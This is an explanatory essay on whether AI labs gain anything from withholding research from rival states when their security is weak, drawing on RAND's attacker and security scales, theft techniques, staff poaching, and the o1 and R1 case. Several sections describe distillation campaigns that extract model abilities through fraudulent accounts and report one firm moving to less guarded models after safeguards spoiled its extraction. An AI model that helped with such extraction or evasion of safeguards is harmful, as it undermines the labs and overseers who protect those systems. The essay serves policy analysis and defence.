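# Does withholding publication protect AI secrets from state spies when lab security is weak?

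## What do AI labs withhold, and what is the disagreement about spies?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Until the early 2020s, their researchers published much as academics do. In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a freely available paper, and competitors built on it. Labs have since become less open. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

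Many people in public debate now also argue for withholding research because open papers help rival states, particularly China. Critics reply that a well-funded intelligence service can take what it wants from a badly defended company, so withholding mostly keeps research from people who would never steal it. Defenders of withholding answer that stealing research is still harder than reading a published paper. Much of the disagreement is over the fairly narrow factual question of how much a foreign state loses when a lab with weak security decides not to publish.

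A lab withholds publication when it chooses not to release a research result in a paper, report, talk or code. This differs from legal classification, under which a government forbids disclosure and can punish it. Withholding also isn't a security measure, because it doesn't change which engineers know the result or which servers store it.

### What a lab can keep back

A research project can produce papers, code, training recipes and model weights, which help an outsider in different ways. A paper explains an idea and reports experiments that compare it with the alternatives, so a reader learns what worked and sometimes what failed. Code puts the idea in a form that a computer can run. A training recipe is the full set of choices behind a particular model: which data to use, in what proportions and order, with what settings, and what to do when training becomes unstable. Model weights are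 the file of learned numbers that makes up the finished model, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run it.

Labs can release any of these without the rest. "Open source" in AI usually refers to weights that anyone can download, often without the training data or the full recipe. A lab can also publish a method and keep the model that uses it private.

No paper contains a large model's weights, which run to billions of numbers. What a paper can carry is know-how, and RAND, an American policy research organisation, has tried to say exactly what that covers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, define an algorithmic insight as a new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. They sort insights by the stage at which they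 apply:

- **Pretraining and training-time insights** improve a model before or during its main training. The transformer is an example.
- **Post-training insights** improve a model that already exists, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and further training steers the model towards the kind they prefer.
- **Inference and deployment insights** make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. Quantization, for instance, stores the weights with less numerical precision, so that they take up less memory.

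The definition covers both the breakthrough and the practical details of making it work, but not weights, raw datasets, computing power or general knowledge that is already public. A paper may therefore give away only part of an insight. An author can state the principle of a training method in a page, while a complete training system may fill tens of thousands of lines of code. A thief inside the lab's network could in principle copy all of that code, whereas a reader of the paper gets only what the authors chose to explain. But the explanation is also useful, and stolen files may come without one.

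Valuable insights can be small and easy to pass on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts in AI and security, and workshop participants said that something as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Products can reveal other insights. Once a company sells a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before it answers, competitors know that the approach exists and can start to reverse-engineer it. Another group may also find the same insight independently, within weeks or after years. Withholding a paper can therefore protect an insight most when the product doesn't reveal it and nobody else is close to finding it.

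Stolen weights and stolen insights also have different uses. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. Using a stolen insight takes chips, data and skilled engineers, but the thief can apply it to one generation of models after another. The RAND team's example is RLHF. A rival that had learned the technique before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have made every later language model it trained more usable.

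### Why insights matter

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. He added that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, less than outsiders tended to estimate. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also credited better algorithms with a large part of the recent gains, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 in *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

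Outside researchers have estimated the rate of this progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a reduction of roughly 2.8-fold a year. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, is about sixfold a year. If a lab could keep two years of such progress to itself, a rival would need roughly 8 to 36 times as much computing power to match the lab's models.

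That calculation gives an upper bound on what secrecy could be worth. The yearly rates describe the whole field, including results that everybody has read and results that several groups found independently, so one withheld paper accounts for only a small part of them. The RAND team use the Chinese company DeepSeek to show algorithms making up for scarce hardware, but that example needs similar care. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

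### Silence and security are separate decisions

A lab can stop publishing without improving its defences, and it can improve its defences while it goes on publishing. That makes four combinations.

| | Weak security | Strong security |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab publishes the result** | Everyone can read it, and a spy has little reason to steal it | Everyone can read it, while the lab still guards its weights, code and customer data |
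| **Lab withholds the result** | Honest outsiders go without it, and a spy may not | Honest outsiders go without it, and a spy faces a real obstacle |

Quantitative trading firms are an example from outside AI of silence with strong security. They depend on methods that an employee could explain in an hour, and some have kept those methods secret for years. The dispute about spies concerns the lower left cell, silence with weak security, where the lab withholds its research from honest readers but does little to keep it from anyone else.

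Real labs do not fit neatly into one cell, because a lab may protect some assets better than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it reasonable for a lab that considers its weights the more likely target to defend them against much stronger attackers than it does its insights. Such a lab could truthfully call itself well secured while poorly protecting the kind of knowledge that a paper would have revealed.

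### The sceptical argument

Stated as premises and a conclusion, the case against silence runs like this:

1. Security at frontier labs is weak enough for a capable state to steal what it wants.
2. A state that can steal a result gains little from reading it in a paper.
3. Academics, safety researchers, smaller companies and allied institutions do not steal, so they depend on publication.
4. Therefore, as long as security stays weak, withholding publication costs those groups a good deal and costs rival states very little.

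The best-known proponents of this view have each argued for parts of it. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the boldest version of the claim about theft in a social-media post in March 2024. He compared security at OpenAI and other American AI labs to Swiss cheese, said a spy need only bribe the cleaners to plug devices into laptops, and added his "own assumption" that China was already downloading all the labs' research and code every night. The post bears directly on publication because research and code contain the labs' insights, but he offered no evidence of a particular theft.

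Andreessen made this claim while quarrelling with Vinod Khosla, an early OpenAI investor who had defended the company's decision to publish less, and that context affects how much weight to give it. He was pushing Khosla's comparison between advanced AI and the atomic bomb until it looked absurd, and he ended his post by demanding that the government nationalize OpenAI immediately. Hetzner (2024), in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’*, reported that Andreessen then explained that he did not want the government to intervene and had meant to expose the folly of closed development. Read literally, though, the post proposes putting leaky labs under state protection, which is not the remedy sceptics usually suggest.

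Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a July 2024 essay, that closing American models would not keep them from China. His reasons were that America's adversaries are good at espionage, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are far from able to stop such theft. He expected that if models were closed, a few big companies and the adversaries would have the best systems, while universities, start-ups and small businesses would miss out.

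His claim is about weights, and extending it to papers would require further argument. Some insights are easier to steal than weights because they fit in a sentence, so a thief does not need to copy any files. Others are harder to steal because a working method may be scattered across code, documents and several people's heads, and a thief has to recognise which parts matter. Stealing a model can also reveal some of the techniques used to build it.

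Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's co-founder at a16z, went further in April 2026. According to the firm's summary of his remarks, *Ben Horowitz* (2026), Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion", and the attempt locked American innovation behind walls. This goes beyond criticizing present security and implies that better security would not help. The evidence given for this is thin, because the nationality of a company's staff does not show that any of them has passed on a secret.

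Zuckerberg later became more guarded about open release, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*. In his August 2026 essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he supports open source again, arguing that spreading AI widely prevents any company, government or machine from holding too much power. He does not repeat the espionage argument. He does write that competitors copy and absorb innovations "within months", and he defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs, as learning from what anyone can observe. A sceptic can use both points, since they suggest that secrets do not last even without spies. But in the same passage Zuckerberg calls a two-month advantage "incredibly valuable", and he supports export controls on chips because they slow foreign labs down. Someone with those views cannot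 dismiss withholding merely because it delays a rival by only a couple of months. He would have to argue that it does not delay the rival at all, or that the delay harms other people too much.

All three men have money at stake in openness. Andreessen and Horowitz run a firm that invests in AI start-ups, which benefit from free models and published methods. Meta does not depend on selling access to its models, as Zuckerberg noted in 2024, so giving them away costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported a related criticism of that essay. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg that open-source AI is important, but said that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's systems. The other side has interests too. Khosla had invested in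 OpenAI, and a lab that stops publishing keeps its methods from American competitors as well as Chinese ones. These interests don't settle whether the premises are true, but they are a reason to want evidence beyond the speakers' confidence.

### The argument for securing the secrets

The best-known opposing case is Situational Awareness, an essay series published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had just founded an AI investment firm. He described the labs in nearly the same way as Andreessen, whose post he quoted in support. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no vetting or internal barriers, and that a spy could learn a good deal by going to parties in San Francisco or looking through office windows. But he took the leaks as a reason to start practising secrecy properly, while Andreessen had used them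 to mock it.

He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, and thought that keeping their insights secret could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. In his view, the lead had been small until recently because everyone published. Now that the leading labs had stopped, he expected the gap between them and everyone else to widen, unless the secrets leaked. He thought labs could protect their secrets, partly because he believed that few people need the key details of any one breakthrough, and partly because trading firms already protect similarly portable knowledge.

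He also responded to the objection that no company can keep out a determined state. He thought China had not yet grasped how important advanced AI would be and had not committed its full espionage effort, so labs had to stay ahead of the spying they actually faced, starting with ordinary commercial precautions and moving to government help as the threat grew. He answered the complaint that security slows research by arguing that an American lead growing at 90 per cent of its former speed is better than one that thieves erase completely. A single lab may disagree, because its own research slows while the whole country shares the benefit.

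Aschenbrenner distinguished insights from weights more sharply than Zuckerberg did. He thought stealing GPT-4's weights would do China little good, and that weights would become critical only when models approached human-level ability. He thought insights needed protection years earlier, because researchers were already working out the methods that such models would use. He predicted that without better security, the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026.

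Aschenbrenner, though alarmed about China, wanted labs to combine withholding research with strong security, so his argument doesn't quite defend withholding at a badly secured lab. His description of the labs in 2024 implies that withholding alone was protecting rather little. Anyone who defends withholding before security improves needs a further argument. One possible argument is that a lab can tighten its security later but cannot take back a published paper. Another is that even easy theft gives a spy less than publication would, or gives it later and with more effort.

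### Which premises are in dispute

Aschenbrenner and the sceptics agree that lab security was weak in 2024 but disagree about whether it must stay weak. Horowitz implies that it must when he talks of a delusion. If he is right, the case against withholding publication holds for as long as labs employ the people they do. That case would weaken with every improvement in a lab's defences if Aschenbrenner is right that the problem is temporary.

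Defenders of withholding mainly object to the claim that a state able to steal from a lab gains little from a paper. A state that can enter a lab's network may not have done so, and one that has may not have found, copied and understood everything of value there. Andreessen assumed that spies download everything every night. If they get less than that, a paper could still reveal something they had missed or had not known to look for.

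The claim that honest outsiders depend on publication gets less attention, but Aschenbrenner disputes part of what sceptics conclude from it. He wrote that nearly all frontier algorithmic progress now happens inside the labs and that academia is "surprisingly irrelevant". If so, shutting academics out would do little to slow the advance of AI capabilities. His remark doesn't address how withholding results would affect people who want them for other purposes, such as testing a model for dangerous behaviour or defending a hospital's computers against it.

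## How can a foreign state learn what a lab has not published?

Andreessen imagined spies bribing a lab's cleaners. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 techniques, including bribery, for getting an algorithmic insight without permission. A foreign state may not need to steal anything, because its companies can copy what a lab's product does, hire people who worked there, or reach the same result through their own research. How much withholding a paper keeps from a rival depends on how well these routes work and how much of the paper's content they provide.

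### Theft

RAND's list rests largely on expert judgement. In May 2025 the team consulted 20 experts through a workshop in San Francisco, with half taking part remotely in their own time. The experts marked which techniques attackers at different levels of skill and funding could carry out, and the team combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5. It also searched published accounts of espionage and asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading labs, to point out errors and omissions.

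The 44 techniques fall into nine categories, which include hacking, stolen passwords, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers and spying through people. Most of the techniques also threaten model weights, and RAND listed those in a 2024 report on protecting weights. Six are specific to insights, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it or showing it. A spy might approach former employees, draw information out of current ones in conversation, watch or listen from outside a building, do the same from inside it, or read a screen over someone's shoulder. The sixth technique is to tamper with training data so that a model later reveals insights.

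A lab can remove many opportunities to steal its weights by keeping them on a few servers and banning copies on laptops, but it can't confine an insight that its researchers use every day. That insight is in the code on their computers, in design documents, chat messages and slides for executives, and in several people's memories. The RAND team also saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a lab can't count on its most important secrets being the hardest to steal.

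Human intelligence, or spying through people, worried the experts most. It includes bribery, extortion, seduction and getting a spy hired. It also includes unintentional leaks, as when a researcher says too much at a conference or dinner to someone who asks good questions. Software that blocks suspicious downloads can't stop leaks of that kind.

The experts also thought amateurs could carry out several of the techniques, such as using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems or tricking staff. These take little skill because they rely on someone at the lab making a mistake.

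All this supports the sceptics' view that getting in is easy, but it is weaker evidence about what an intruder would come away with. Each technique is only one step, and a real operation usually combines several. An amateur who finds a working password may never reach the research code, or may not recognise an important training method when they see it. The experts judged what attackers could do, and nobody in the exercise measured how often attacks succeed. The experts also disagreed about defences against the most elaborate spying. Some with ordinary cybersecurity backgrounds doubted that soundproof rooms and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most from the intelligence world thought them essential against states.

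### What a state can afford

"A capable state" is a vague term, so RAND rates attackers on a scale of operational capacity from OC1 to OC5. The levels apply to individual operations, and one intelligence service can run operations at several levels.

| Level | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OC1** | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
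| **OC2** | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| **OC3** | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but good access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| **OC4** | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and similar work | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
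| **OC5** | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

OC4 and OC5 attackers also have state help that money can't easily buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications.

The most important difference between the top two levels is how often a state can use them. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. At the upper limits, 100 OC4 operations would occupy 10,000 people for a year and cost $1 billion, the same as one OC5 operation. Because there are only a few frontier labs, one of these powers could run an OC4 operation against each lab every year and still have most of its capacity free for foreign ministries and arms makers. It would run an OC5 operation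 against a lab only if the lab ranked among its most important targets anywhere.

The sceptics' premise about theft holds in ordinary years as long as labs are vulnerable to OC4 attacks, the routine operations of a leading cyber power. Even if Aschenbrenner was right in 2024 that China had not yet committed its full espionage effort to AI, it could easily have mounted a large routine one.

The headcounts may already be too high. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each used the company's Claude models to keep up campaigns against many victims. Anthropic thought that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If AI can do much of the work of a hundred specialists, leading states can run more operations at this level, and weaker states and criminal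 gangs can start to run some.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires no access to a lab's offices or internal network. A developer sends many questions and tasks to a strong model, the "teacher", saves the answers, and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. DeepSeek openly trained smaller models on the output of R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, one with about 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark in DeepSeek's tests.

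The student picks up the teacher's behaviour, but the student's developer doesn't learn how the teacher acquired it. Records of the teacher's step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because they give the student worked solutions to imitate, not just final answers. Some labs therefore hide or summarise their models' reasoning, and distillers work to recover it. A teacher can also grade the student's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for its own reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results.

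Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it reported in the same post that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had conducted more than 16 million exchanges with the model through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September, Anthropic had detected further campaigns by seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day.

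These figures count conversations, not how much the student models improved. Anthropic's experiments suggest the effect could be large, since it got significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. The company has a stake in the matter, because it loses business to these competitors and campaigns for export controls on chips. But it can see its own traffic, and it traced some of the accounts to particular researchers.

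On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI took up the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said it was happening "likely with Chinese government awareness".

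The agencies accused Beijing of knowing about the campaigns, but not of ordering them or receiving the results, so the advisory is mainly evidence about Chinese companies. A state gains from what its companies learn, but it may have to ask or compel them to share that knowledge.

The dates are also a problem. The agencies list a dozen American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of them came out after R1 did, and GPT-5 came out only in August 2025, after the stated period had ended. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released during 2025. Either way, DeepSeek can't have used most of the listed models to build the original R1.

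Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded the next day, telling the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and crediting China's progress to technological self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the reporter's request for comment. Mao also said she had not read the specific reports, according to *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

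The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. The ministry had responded in a similar way earlier, when US officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. CSET, the Georgetown research centre that translated that response in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, noted that the ministry flatly denied the distillation while arguing that companies in both countries do it. According to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*,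 the foreign ministry had not answered the specific allegations, and neither, as far as was publicly known, had the companies.

Independent researchers have questioned some details of Washington's account. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that several saw no evidence for the US claim about Kimi K3, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Seven weeks later, the agencies wrote in their advisory that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5.

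Chinese companies have probably trained on American models' answers on a large scale, given Anthropic's account records and the Chinese commerce ministry's defense of the practice. It is much less certain that this distillation is the core of their progress, because nobody outside the companies knows how good their models would have been without it.

Distillation also has limits. A distiller can copy only a model it can reach, and Anthropic saw no attempts against its Mythos models, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Safeguards can help too. Z.AI tried to extract the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable but gave up after Anthropic's protections spoiled the results, and moved to models its staff thought less well guarded. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that distillers end up with cheaper models that lack the originals' full capabilities, according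 to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

### Hiring the people who know

Researchers who change employer take with them what they remember, including the unpublished insight itself and details that rarely reach a paper, such as which experiments failed and which ideas the lab thinks deserve more money. Core Memory Podcast's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with OpenAI's chief research officer Mark Chen, describes a lab of about 500 people under "constant recruiting raids". Chen helps rank about 300 internal projects to allocate computing power among them. A competitor that hired someone familiar with that ranking would learn where OpenAI expected progress, even if the recruit never described a method.

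The law gives labs limited protection when employees leave. California, where most American frontier labs have their headquarters, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law still forbids departing employees to take files or disclose confidential methods, but a court would struggle to separate a secret from a researcher's general skill. Courts have even less power once the researcher works abroad.

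The competitors that the podcast's presenters mention are Meta and Google, so the raids are better evidence of how insights spread between Californian companies than of how they reach China. But an insight that has spread to three American companies is easier to steal, because a spy can target the one with the weakest security. A foreign company can also legally recruit staff from any of the three, without help from an intelligence service.

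### Finding the same thing independently

A foreign lab may make the discovery itself. Its researchers have read the same older papers and face many of the same problems, and they may have learned from a competitor's product that a solution exists. That knowledge helps a lot, because research managers are more willing to commit months of computing to an idea once somebody else has shown that it works.

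The products a lab sells can speed up its competitors' search for the techniques it keeps secret. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude and also used it to help with research on model architecture and to build training environments for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's o1 is the best-known recent case of a withheld method that a Chinese lab matched. When OpenAI released a preview on 12 September 2024, Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described it as a model that spends more time thinking before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that the model did better with more training and more thinking time, but it did not publish the detailed method and hid the raw reasoning from users.

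DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's release, it published R1, with downloadable weights and a paper on the training method. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks and came close on several others.

The central method was fairly simple. DeepSeek gave a model problems whose answers a computer could check, let it make many attempts, and trained it to favour the attempts that ended correctly. This works only if the model can already get the answer right some of the time. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* that if the right answer is among a model's 15 most likely guesses, the training can make it the most likely one. DeepSeek's V3 Base was already good enough for this,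 and better than GPT-4o at reasoning problems. A lab without a strong base model would have gained much less from knowing the method.

OpenAI had also given away more than it may have intended. In *o1 a technical primer*, written in December 2024, the month before R1 came out, the AI safety researcher Jesse Hoogland concluded from public clues that o1's advance lay mainly in its data and training process, not its architecture. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had said that the team was planning how to give o1 certain abilities when the model began "figuring [it] out on its own", and from this Hoogland ruled out any theory in which OpenAI had programmed those abilities in. He thought OpenAI had "leaked enough bits to tightly constrain the space of possibilities". Clues like these still leave several candidate methods to try. DeepSeek's paper saved its readers that work by describing the method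 that succeeded and two more complicated approaches that had failed.

Within days, people disputed whether DeepSeek had made the discovery independently. Chen congratulated the company in a social-media post and said its paper showed that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. The same week, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but he gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI has kept up the accusation, telling American lawmakers in February 2026 that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026).

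Chen and Sacks could both have been right, since a company can develop its own training method and still use answers from a competitor's model as data. In a version of its paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI. It acknowledged that V3 Base might have absorbed text from OpenAI's models by accident, because such text was already widespread on the web. The AI researcher Huan Sun found the denial as convincing as anyone could expect from a publication, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face couldn't be completely sure, but he thought other labs' replication attempts showed that the training method probably didn't need OpenAI's examples.

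The most likely explanation for R1's method is therefore that DeepSeek discovered it independently, with help from public hints. OpenAI also hid o1's reasoning, which makes simple copying less likely because ordinary users never saw the transcripts that would have been most useful for distillation.

Sceptics can fairly argue that withholding the recipe gave OpenAI a lead of only about four months. Defenders can reply that this counts only from the product's launch. According to Willison, rumours about the project, codenamed Strawberry, had been circulating before then, yet no competitor had released anything comparable. Four months is also twice the lead that Zuckerberg thought so valuable.

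The single case of o1 and R1 can't show how long AI secrets usually last. The case is known because DeepSeek matched o1's method and published its own. Outsiders can't count the techniques that only one lab has found. The secret behind o1 was also easy to notice, since any user could see that the model reasoned before answering.

### What each route delivers

The routes differ in what a state gets from them and in whether a lab can narrow them by withholding a paper.

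| Route | What the state gets | Effect of withholding the paper |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading a paper** | The idea, evidence that it works, sometimes the failures | Closes the route |
| **Conversation with staff** | An idea or a hint, often without the details | Narrows it only if staff also stop talking about the work |
| **Breaking into the network** | Working code and internal documents, perhaps weights | None on the break-in |
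| **Hiring staff** | Know-how, including what failed | None |
| **Distillation** | A copy of some abilities, without the method | None |
| **Independent discovery** | The idea, and a working version of its own | Slows it, though a product may still give clues |

A break-in can yield the most information, but stolen files often lack the explanation that a paper would give. Thieves may be getting better at working without one. Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to Russian espionage stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system. The hackers, who used AI throughout their operations, spent several days taking the kit apart and worked out the product's design, components and suppliers. The kit was probably easier to understand than a lab's private training code, because developers' kits are made for other programmers to use.

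How easily others can distill a lab's model depends on whom the lab lets use it and how much of its reasoning they can see. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1, and it also hid the model's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning, rather than withholding the training method, made o1 harder to copy.

A company that has distilled a model may still want the paper explaining how that model was trained. Training on the model's answers can bring the company's own model closer to it, but doesn't show the company how to train a better one. ABC News quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling American models. That would be true of a company that only distilled, but DeepSeek had its own training method by January 2025 and described it in a paper that any other distiller could start from.

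## How secure are AI labs, and have state services got in?

When Andreessen wrote that China was downloading the labs' research every night, he combined three claims that each need their own evidence: that a state could break into the labs, that somebody already had, and that Chinese intelligence now held their research. A leading state could very probably have broken into most frontier labs in 2025. Several breaches of AI companies are public, and state hackers have certainly broken into Microsoft, OpenAI's long-time investor and cloud provider. But nobody has shown publicly that an intelligence service holds a frontier lab's current research.

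### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) rates defences for model weights from SL1 to SL5. A lab reaches a level when it could probably stop attackers with the same number on the OC scale.

| Level | What a lab at this level could probably stop |
|---|---|
| **SL1** | An amateur's attempt |
| **SL2** | A professional hacker looking for easy targets |
| **SL3** | A crime syndicate, or an insider acting alone |
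| **SL4** | Most routine operations by a leading state |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom held senior posts at frontier AI companies. It lists the precautions each level requires. At SL3, for example, a lab must put its weights behind interfaces that let people use a model but not copy it.

For spying, the important gap is between SL3 and SL4. A lab at SL3 should be able to keep out ordinary criminals, but it would probably fail to stop the kind of operation that a leading cyber power can run more than 100 times a year.

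RAND's 2024 scale covers only weights. RAND has since written a matching scale for insights, and now calls the weights scale WSL and the insights scale ISL. It started with weights partly because they are easier to protect. Weights can fill terabytes, so a lab has some chance of noticing when somebody copies them, and few people need to read the whole file. A high rating for weights therefore does not mean a lab protects its insights equally well.

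### Assessments since 2024

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a safety framework with security levels from 0 to 4, roughly parallel to RAND's five. Aschenbrenner pointed out that the company placed its existing measures at level 0, although he thought its security might be the best of any lab. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had told members of the US House of Representatives that it was rethinking how to publish its work because of what China might do with it, according to The Washington Times (2024). So at least one leading lab was considering publishing less because of China while its weights had, by its own later rating, only basic protection.

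The same newspaper article reported on interviews by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies. They had talked to insiders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs in coordination with the State Department. They described researchers taking their laptops to a nearby Starbucks to work, and security assessments that were "totally untethered to reality". Edouard Harris also said that American work was "just being stolen on a routine basis".

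The interviews are decent evidence of careless habits in 2024 but much weaker evidence of theft, because the article describes no particular case. To protect their sources, the brothers also declined to say which labs had which problems, so outsiders could not check their claims. The State Department said their assessment did not explicitly represent the government's views.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on model weights, gave reasons to think even a careful lab would be exposed. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure" compared with other software. He said companies were rushing products to market, hardly anyone audited the software built into AI chips, and training programs depended on large amounts of code from many outside sources.

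Nevo also calculated the risk from staff. Suppose a chief executive gives 50 employees permission to read the weights and is 98 per cent sure that each of them would never leak. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so there are almost two chances in three that at least one of them would leak. The 98 per cent is illustrative, and someone willing to leak may never get an offer. Still, as Nevo said, most companies would struggle to find 50 people they trusted even that much.

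The most useful overall estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a group of about 40 people working on how labs could reach SL5. In *Security*, a talk given on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) judged that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4, while some remained far lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that labs do not publish such ratings. Her estimate carries some weight because her job brings her into contact with lab security staff, but the job also gives her a reason to stress how far labs have to go.

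If Thiergart was right, a leading state could have taken weights from most labs with a routine operation in 2025. It could probably have taken algorithmic insights too, which she thought were much harder to secure because one might be only a couple of lines of code. Her estimate is now a year and a half old, so labs have had time to improve their security and attackers have had time to adopt AI tools. In that talk, she said somebody had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in Linux, the operating system that most servers run, and called this a new milestone for AI in hacking.

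### Which attackers the labs leave out

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced models in 2025. Most such measures are voluntary. Several companies specify in their frameworks which thieves they intend to stop, and by implication which they do not.

Anthropic's was the most explicit. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it adopted a standard meant to protect the model's weights from criminals, corporate spies, most insiders and states that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders who could get access to the systems that handle the weights, state operations aimed specifically at Anthropic, or about ten other groups with resources similar to a state's. xAI promised in 2025 to keep its critical model information safe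 from a "motivated non-state actor", a promise that does not cover states.

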